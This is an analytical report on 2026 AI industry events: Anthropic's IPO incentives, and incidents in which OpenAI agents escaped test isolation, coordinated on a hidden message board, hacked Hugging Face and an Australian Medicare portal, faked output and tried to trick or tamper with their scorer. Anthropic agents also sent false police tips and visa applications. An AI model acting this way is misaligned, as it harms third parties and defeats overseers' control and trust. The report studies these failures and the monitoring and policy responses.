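Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus American companies file before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares sold for $83 each, and Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that they opened at $111.50, valuing the company at around $2 trillion. They closed at just over $97, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, which implies a value of roughly $1.75 trillion. OpenAI had not listed its shares. Yeni Şafak reported in October that OpenAI planned to wait until 2027 and see how the market received Anthropic.

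Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) gives an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year. The much larger net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that investors could convert into shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes that charge to the company's rising value and considers Anthropic profitable.

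The company's spending commitments are larger still. Yeni Şafak reports that since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay whatever happens to its business. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026, or about six years at the third quarter's faster rate. The Los Angeles Times puts the total at roughly $500 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. The estimates differ largely because some include contracts that Anthropic could still cancel or has only planned.

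### How investment affects belief and action

Investment could make agreement harder by changing what people believe or by stopping them from acting on beliefs they already hold. It could do so through at least four mechanisms, which would call for different remedies.

Motivated reasoning changes what people believe. An engineer who owns shares in her employer can misjudge the danger in an ambiguous test result without lying. She only has to check alarming results more carefully than reassuring ones, and she may not notice that she is doing it. The ambiguity Anthropic describes in its biological tests leaves plenty of room for this. Anthropic says it added the stricter safeguards when it was unsure, which counts against such a bias, but only for safeguards it could afford.

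*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, well above the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. His estimate suggests that motivated reasoning doesn't simply make people in AI companies think that AI is safe. It may instead affect what they believe about their own company. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic suggests in its prospectus that it is the company best placed to deal with AI risk. Someone who believes that can be sincerely frightened of AI and still think the safest course is for their own employer to build it.

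Competition can prevent action even among people who agree about the danger. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious rivals. Customers switch quickly to better models, and more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Yeni Şafak also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download are only about four months behind the private ones. If those models kept improving at the same rate, a company that paused alone for six months could be selling a worse model than its customers could get for free.

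Competition also pushes companies towards using AI to build better AI, one of the activities they describe as most dangerous. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop" in this way, and finds that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns in the same filing that models built this way could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them.

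Obligations to investors and creditors are a separate constraint, because a company would have them even if it had no rivals. Under its agreements with SpaceXAI, the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, more than half of its average monthly revenue in the third quarter. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default.

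But these obligations would not rule out a short pause. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand before the offering at $131 billion, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the company expected the offering to raise about $79 billion more. Together, these sums exceed everything Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI. Anthropic could also keep selling its existing models while it paused training new ones. It would find a pause of several years much harder to survive.

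Anthropic's new public shareholders cannot force it to hurry, because its seven founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes. Google and Amazon have more influence, since they own part of Anthropic, rent computers to it and resell its models. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports that they also joined other technology companies in a $26 billion private purchase of shares alongside the public offering.

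The timing suggests that these obligations were not the main reason for dropping the pledge. Anthropic changed its policy in February, before it signed the $110 billion Amazon agreement in April and the SpaceXAI agreements between May and October. Its directors could have expected to need such contracts, and may have wanted more freedom before selling shares, but nothing in the published documents shows this. Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and the wording about a "significant lead" closely fits that explanation.

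The last mechanism affects governments more than companies. Growth, share prices and public budgets can come to depend on AI spending, which makes restrictions expensive for people outside the industry. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that in 2026 AI companies accounted for nearly three quarters of the gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Many pension funds hold those shares, and governments tax the profits. A finance minister who considered AI dangerous could still fear that a halt might cause a recession. The minister might then lose an election over the recession long before anyone could tell whether the halt had been necessary.

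If AI is less profitable than expected, the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and revenue that never arrives. A decision to restrict AI could have similar effects. Moran reports that the rally in AI shares had already weakened by November because of worries about capital spending and demand, and American share indexes were at seven-month lows when Anthropic listed. A crash could slow AI development without any agreement on the risks. It could also make governments more reluctant to regulate the remaining companies.

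### Warnings from the companies with the most to lose

The companies with the most money at stake in AI are among those that warn most about its dangers, so investment does not simply make people deny them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It reports that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may make it less able to measure whether they are safe. It also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. In September, Amodei and other company leaders went further and called for the industry to slow down.

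The warning in the prospectus is very weak evidence of the company's sincerity, because a cynical company would probably have included it too. American companies that hide a known danger from investors can be sued, so their lawyers have a strong incentive to list whatever might go wrong. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

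Readers also judge the strength of the warnings differently. Nolan calls the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company planning to sell shares. Mowshowitz says the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, and thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says much less about the risks to everyone else. These judgements are compatible, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild for a company whose head thinks the chance of AI destroying humanity is at least 10%.

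Investors were not put off, and demand was strong enough for Anthropic to raise the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million and set the price above its planned range. This demand does not show that the buyers think AI is safe. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction, and otherwise expects Anthropic's shares to double and government bonds to gain a fifth. If everyone dies, both investments are worthless. The shares do better in every case where he survives, so he buys them. A company's share price can fall because of harms that lead to lawsuits or lost customers, but financial markets have no good way to put a price on extinction.

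### What are the companies' motives?

The companies' leaders may mean their warnings. The warnings may instead be marketing, as some people also suspected of the 2023 statement on extinction, or a way to get rules that the companies can afford and smaller rivals can't. Michael Hiltzik has argued in Los Angeles Times columns that apocalyptic fears distract people from AI's present harms, as its promoters hope, and that the rules the big companies propose amount to self-regulation.

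*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes the awkward timing of *When AI Builds Itself*, an Anthropic report arguing that the world should preserve the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. Anthropic published it on 4 June 2026, three days after submitting a confidential draft of its prospectus. Telling future shareholders that the main product might have to stop improving is a strange way to attract them, though a cynic could still see the report as publicity for the share sale. The proposal also committed Anthropic to little, because, as Tech Trenches points out, the company would pause only if its competitors verifiably did the same.

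Jack Clark, one of the report's two authors, worked at OpenAI in 2019 and explained at the time why the company considered its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release. This suggests that he was worried about AI before there was so much money in it. Critics can answer that the GPT-2 warning also brought OpenAI publicity, and that the model turned out to be harmless by later standards.

Anthropic's dispute with the American military is better evidence of sincerity because it hurt the company. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, the same month it dropped the pledge, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Department of War also designated the company a national security risk, and Anthropic was still fighting that decision in court when it published its prospectus. There it warned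 investors that the dispute could significantly harm its reputation however the litigation ended. A company interested only in publicity could have found a less damaging way to get it. But refusing certain customers or uses is much less expensive than ceasing to build better models.

The theory about burdening smaller rivals also has a problem, because version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy recommends that regulators try to spare smaller developers unnecessary costs. But small companies may not be the rivals Anthropic fears. Its prices are under pressure from large developers that let anyone download their models, such as China's Moonshot. Anthropic also recommends that developers of dangerous models show that thieves could not steal them and cause catastrophic harm. A company that gives its model away could hardly meet that requirement. The rule might still be a good one, because nobody can recall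 a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic therefore has both a commercial reason and a safety reason to support the rule, so its support reveals little about its motives.

Cases where the motives conflict would be more informative. If a company wants rules that burden its rivals, it should lose interest in those that would burden it more. If its warnings are marketing, they should emphasise how powerful its models are and become milder when they frighten customers or investors. Mowshowitz's finding that Anthropic plays down the danger in its prospectus is slight evidence of this, although companies write cautiously in legal documents anyway. Private records would help more. A coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to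 obtain internal messages, the public may learn whether executives say the same things in private.

The most direct test would be for a company to pause alone. When the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. Unlike the February policy, his promise had no condition about a lead over competitors. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. The promise and the policy would conflict if a rival caught up while Anthropic had a model that it could not show to be safe. If Anthropic then waited, that would be strong evidence that it meant its warnings. But outsiders would have to know that the model existed and why Anthropic was holding it back, and for now they would mostly rely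 on the company to tell them.

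## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as a test of warning shots

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, without being told to, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to store and share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the break-in as a "warning shot" for OpenAI and for the world. People who expect progress to bring consensus have long predicted an event of roughly this kind, so it is a good test of whether such events persuade anyone. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, and by early December both OpenAI and Anthropic had made short or partial pauses. By then, any change in public opinion was too small to measure reliably, and Congress had passed no law in response.

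### What happened

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using weaker safeguards than in its products. Each agent, a model that works through a long task on its own, had to retrieve a hidden code by exploiting a software flaw. Some of the 898 tasks may have no solution, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but agents stuck on the unsolved tasks found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

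Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its own systems on 19 July, traced the break-in to its agents the next day, and announced this on 21 July. By then, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

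OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published their own the same day, after three investigators had spent a total of six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a multi-day hack that agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

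METR and Redwood found that within about four hours, before the attack on Hugging Face began, the agents had already worked out a general way to get the test's answers. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it to stop it from rejecting their answers as cheating. Others joined to find solutions to particular tasks, or credentials the group could share. Fortune (2026) had initially reported, in July, that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data.

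According to OpenAI, the agents were wrong about how they would be scored. They had read a public description of the test, but OpenAI's own version didn't check how an agent had found its answer. Many already had the correct answer and kept attacking another company, even though this didn't improve their score.

The agents were not trying to harm anyone, but one went ahead with the attack after reasoning that it was "arguably unauthorized". More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained output that an agent had deliberately faked. The faked output was easy to spot, and Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the scorer.

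Anthropic had the same problem. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed its cases on 30 July and blamed misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic disclosed more incidents in October. Its agents had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police.

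### How it scores on the eight criteria

The break-in fairly clearly meets three of MIRI's eight criteria for an effective warning shot, because it was likely, timely and attributable to AI. It was not visceral, and no response was ready. The evidence is mixed on the remaining criteria of suddenness, unexpectedness and backlash.

The break-in passes the test of being likely because it happened, and Anthropic's disclosures suggest that it wasn't a freak event. It also seems to have come in time, since OpenAI was still able to stop the test runs and quarantine the model mainly responsible. But nobody can be sure how long governments have to prevent something worse. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar capabilities soon.

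The break-in's main strength as a warning shot is that it could be attributed to AI. The developer had records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and it publicly admitted that its agents were responsible and that no human had directed them. In an AI-assisted pandemic, investigators might never prove that AI had helped.

People still disagree about why it happened. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by IANS, a firm that advises corporate security teams, emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI itself concluded that the failure was as much one of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The company found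 that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

These explanations are compatible, but they support different remedies. People who blame security will want better alarms and stricter isolation, while people who blame alignment will doubt that isolation can hold as models improve and will want companies to train models differently or stop training them. A sceptic could add that OpenAI had told its agents to hack and rewarded them for succeeding. The outside investigators could not settle the dispute because their agreement with OpenAI let them examine how the agents behaved but not how well the safeguards worked.

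The break-in was not visceral. Nobody was hurt, OpenAI's customers kept their service and their data, and most people have probably never used Hugging Face. By contrast, the Colonial Pipeline attack left drivers queuing for petrol. When Senator Josh Hawley explained the danger at a hearing in September, he used hypothetical examples of agents crashing a hospital emergency room or shutting down a bank, because the real event had hardly any victims that voters would recognise. Jobs are a more personal worry. In June, before the break-in, 53% of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

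The break-in also fails on response availability, because none of the many proposals had broad support in Washington. Hawley favoured making companies legally liable, METR's president wanted more public reporting, and the White House preferred voluntary commitments. At the end of September, Hawley had outlined his bill but not yet introduced it.

The attack was sudden in that it took only three days, but the public learned about it in stages. Hugging Face's disclosure came first and OpenAI's admission five days later, followed by a conference presentation in early August and the two long reports at the end of the month. Reporters had several occasions to write about it, but there was no single day when everybody was shocked together.

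Specialists had reason to expect something like this. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some escapes from test environments. But the break-in went well beyond a single model cheating on a test. Many agents divided up the work, and some volunteered to end their own runs so that the others could learn about the scorer.

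The 2023 forecasters expected their disagreement to narrow most if they learned whether leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The break-in partly resembles that behaviour, since the agents gained access to other companies' computers without permission. But their main aim was to pass a test rather than to survive, and OpenAI began stopping the runs on the day its alarm went off. A sceptic could reasonably become more worried and still not consider the break-in decisive evidence.

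Americans have become no fonder of AI, but few want to give it up. CBS News found in September that people wanted to keep developing it, partly to compete with China and partly because they thought it could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. OpenAI has responded to the break-in by using much more computing power for automated monitoring of its models' reasoning, and argues that safeguards must work at the speed of the agents. That is probably sensible, since people can't read thousands of agents' messages as they are written, but it gives AI a larger role inside AI companies.

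### What the polls can show

Reuters/Ipsos has asked Americans since March 2026 whether AI is having a positive or negative impact on society. In the poll that ended on 20 September, 39% said negative and 11% positive, The Straits Times reports. The negative share was up from 36% in August and was the highest so far.

A rise of three points is too small to show that opinion moved. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, random sampling alone would produce a gap of at least three points, in either direction, about 12% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true change runs from a fall of about one point to a rise of nearly seven, and it should be somewhat wider because pollsters weight their samples to match the population. So the polls are consistent with anything from no change to a change large enough to matter in an election.

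September's figure was the highest in the series, but that adds only a little evidence that opinion changed. If Reuters/Ipsos asked the question every month from March and opinion stayed flat, the seventh reading would be the highest by chance about one time in seven.

The August poll was also taken too late to serve as a baseline for measuring the break-in's effect, because OpenAI had already admitted responsibility. Between the two polls, METR and OpenAI published their reports, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the risk of extinction, and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. If opinion did become more negative in September, any of these events could have been the reason. Isolating the effect of the break-in would require polls taken just before and just after 21 July, with a large sample to detect a small effect.

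In the same September poll, 55% said that slowing down AI development would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. The poll doesn't show whether the break-in persuaded people to support a slowdown, because the company leaders had just endorsed one and most respondents had followed that news.

Many Americans were worried well before July. In May 2023, 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). In August 2025, 67% expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately could not control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). Opinion was also becoming more negative in early 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) found in February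 that more people expected AI's effect on society to be negative than positive. A month later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that more people saw harm in their daily lives.

An event like the break-in can't do much to persuade people who already expect AI to escape control. It could make them care more, or change which dangers they have in mind, but the Reuters/Ipsos question doesn't measure either change.

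An October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll is more informative about which dangers people have in mind. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the highest share for any danger it lists, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. People could naturally have learned from the summer's news that AI can hack without concluding that it could kill everyone. But there are no earlier results for these questions to compare with, and people feared hacking long before AI agents existed.

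In that poll, 57% called AI bad for society. Nearly everyone in the ABC poll chose between good and bad, while about half the Reuters/Ipsos sample gave neither a positive nor a negative answer, so the higher figure doesn't mean that another 18% of Americans turned against AI in a few weeks.

The ABC poll also suggests that opinion may divide along party lines. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say AI was bad for society (63% to 47%) and to see a high risk of extinction (40% to 24%). But majorities in both parties saw a high risk of hacking, so they roughly agree on the danger that resembles the break-in.

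### What companies did

OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible for the attack and tightened its test environments. On 18 August it announced that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks, on systems it meant to release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of preparing its next flagship model, adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

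These pauses are the best evidence that the warning worked. Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to earlier incidents as a collective shrug, and the pauses were clearly more than that. But OpenAI would have had a good reason to stop even if it cared nothing about extinction. Its agents had taken over part of its own research network, and any company would want to repair that before running the same kind of test again. Two weeks is also too short for a leading developer to lose its position, and OpenAI began releasing the more capable GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

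OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Later that month it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes this to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set.

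OpenAI gave up more by shelving a finished model than by delaying a training run for two weeks, so the shelving is stronger evidence that it was willing to make sacrifices. It is harder to say how much the Hugging Face attack in July influenced that decision. OpenAI might have withheld a model that ignored its limits even without the attack, but the attack had shown what such a model could do outside a laboratory and probably made the test results harder to dismiss.

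The September incident can also support either side of the argument about whether organisations learn. It fits Yudkowsky's law of continued failure, since OpenAI's agents were evading its controls again within ten weeks. But OpenAI reacted much faster the second time. Its monitoring had taken until 19 July to raise an alarm about behaviour that began in May, whereas in September the company stopped the run and disclosed what had happened within days.

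### What officials did

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a Senate inquiry into OpenAI over the breach on 10 September (Solender and Curi, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and said it was reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). Senators from both parties also sent separate requests for information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that campaigners welcomed his inquiry as an important step but "only a start".

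Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI" on 30 September. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the subcommittee that agents now do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail. Several senators supported his request for more public reporting of incidents. Andy Kim, a Democrat, said that voluntary measures would not protect critical infrastructure. But *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

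The bill Hawley has outlined would make companies liable for harm caused by agents they designed recklessly, and users liable for deploying agents recklessly. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. People can support liability for harms such as hacked hospitals without having a view on extinction.

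This makes liability a promising area for shared policy, though it wouldn't address every danger. A company that expects to be sued over a bank hack has a reason to prevent it. But no court could make the company pay after human extinction, and because a company can't lose more than it is worth, liability gives it little extra reason to prevent harms larger than that.

The break-in also made some politicians trust AI companies less, which could make a slowdown harder. At the hearing, Hawley rejected an exemption from competition law that would let developers work together, and said he did not want them "colluding any further". Companies might need such an exemption to agree on a joint pause, but someone who thinks the July attack shows that they are careless has a reason to refuse it.

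The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). Two weeks later it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). At about the same time, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. The investigation and lawsuits could lead to orders that bind the companies without new legislation.

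The FTC inquiry is weaker evidence of a response to the break-in than it appears. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry was under way before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. The break-in did not cause the inquiry, though it may have widened it or made it more urgent.

In October the White House acted more directly. President Trump had just created a Super Intelligence Force, a task force headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. After Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, the task force declared that AI companies were obliged to report such incidents and repair the damage. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the task force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions*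 (Gold, 2026) identifies the visa incident as the reason for this first "action".

It isn't clear that the obligation was a legal one. A week later, Clayton still described mandatory reporting as under consideration (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). He was firmer in saying that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website. The task force has 120 days to make recommendations to the president (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026), so they are due in February 2027.

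The visa applications did far less damage than the July attack on Hugging Face. The State Department processed none of them, and no agency system was compromised. Yet they led to a federal demand within about a day, while the July attack had led mostly to questions. One reason is that the task force did not exist in July. Another may be that the agents used a government website, so the problem affected the government directly.

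By December a different AI problem was in the news. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how the company's most advanced chips were reaching China, as KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports. Members of both parties attacked the company for endangering American security because China was getting the chips. This doesn't prove that the Senate had lost interest in rogue agents, since a different committee with different responsibilities held the hearing.

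### Did the warning work?

The main evidence that the break-in worked as a warning shot is how the companies responded. OpenAI gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, held back training and later shelved a model. It also published its own evidence that AI agents had secretly cooperated against its wishes, a possibility that sceptics could dismiss as speculation before 2026. The remaining argument is about what caused the agents to do this and how much worse it could get.

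Four and a half months is also a short time to pass a law. Governments took two years to agree on the Montreal Protocol after scientists reported the ozone hole, and that is one of the fastest successes on record. Katja Grace's account of gradually growing concern would predict much of what happened after July. Senators asked questions, regulators demanded documents, and a task force began drafting recommendations.

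Arguably, the break-in failed as a warning shot because companies can reverse nearly everything they did in response. OpenAI decided when to pause and when to resume, and its agreement with METR and Redwood set the limits of their investigation. The White House accord that leading developers signed in September is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound. If a rival catches up, no federal rule adopted since July would stop OpenAI from resuming the work it paused.

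By MIRI's standard of effective action, the second verdict is better supported so far. The pauses reduced the risk for some weeks, but the companies most able to cause another such incident still decide how much caution is enough. The first verdict could still prove right if the inquiries lead to binding rules, and the task force's recommendations in February will be an early indication. Companies could not drop even a modest binding rule, such as a reporting requirement with penalties, when it became inconvenient.

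## Who learned what, and when: disclosure and secrecy in 2026

People cannot agree on evidence they have not seen, and in 2026 most of the important evidence about frontier AI was in the records of the companies that built it. About three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of this for twelve weeks, and might never have if OpenAI had not sent an email.

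### The Medicare breach, date by date

On 23 November an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages about the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out day by day. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without a password and retrieved both public and non-public data. The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia.

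At that point nobody, including OpenAI, knew about the breach. The company found it while searching billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, so OpenAI knew by then that its agents had broken into a foreign government's system as well as a private company's. When OpenAI published its technical report on Hugging Face on 26 August, it had known about the government breach for at least two weeks but had not told readers, who needed that fact to judge the extent of the problem.

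In an August 2026 survey by JWS Research, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% saw it as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. It described a "security vulnerability", explained how the model had got in, said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and offered a briefing. The agency's security staff did not notice the email until the following afternoon, so OpenAI could believe it had told the Australian government before they had seen the message. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" impact, and took the portal offline that evening.

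The rating was defensible as a measure of the damage to Medicare, but the breach deserved a higher one as evidence about AI, because an agent doing ordinary research had hacked a government. Australia's AI Safety Institute was best placed to make that judgement but was among the last to hear. It learned of the breach on 19 September, after someone in the minister's office pointed out that "we will get asked when they were advised". The prime minister's office found out the same day.

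By then officials were worried about publicity. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff noticed that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents overseas, and wondered whether it would disclose this one too. The agency's head of information security replied that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. The company and the government had known about the breach for some days before Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public in late September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October.

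Security researchers who find a flaw normally tell the owner privately and wait for a repair, since the details would help other attackers. That justified public silence until the portal went offline, and perhaps for longer if other government sites had the same weakness. It doesn't explain why OpenAI took a month to tell the owner.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. His account is believable, and it suggests that OpenAI followed the custom for people who discover a flaw, even though its own agent had exploited this one. Kwon said the company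 had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information. The week before the hearing, it had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. Both accounts may be true, but nobody outside the companies can repeat the searches to check them.

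### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

One way around this problem is to give outsiders access to internal information. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic has warned that models built with AI could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate. METR published its report on 5 November.

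Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, but this figure is also very uncertain. In informal polls, employees reported that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish.

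Readers can check very little of the evidence behind METR's report. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR's account of the redactions appears in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report. METR was free to publish its conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to put it together.

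The redactions cover some of the most important arguments. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Anthropic withheld most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Anthropic's analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next year, but a second opinion would help because METR had changed its mind about this several times as more information came in.

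Secrecy had been a smaller problem earlier in the year. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it saw five passages that were missing from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The later investigation looked much more closely at how Anthropic trains its models, which is probably why so much more of the evidence was sensitive.

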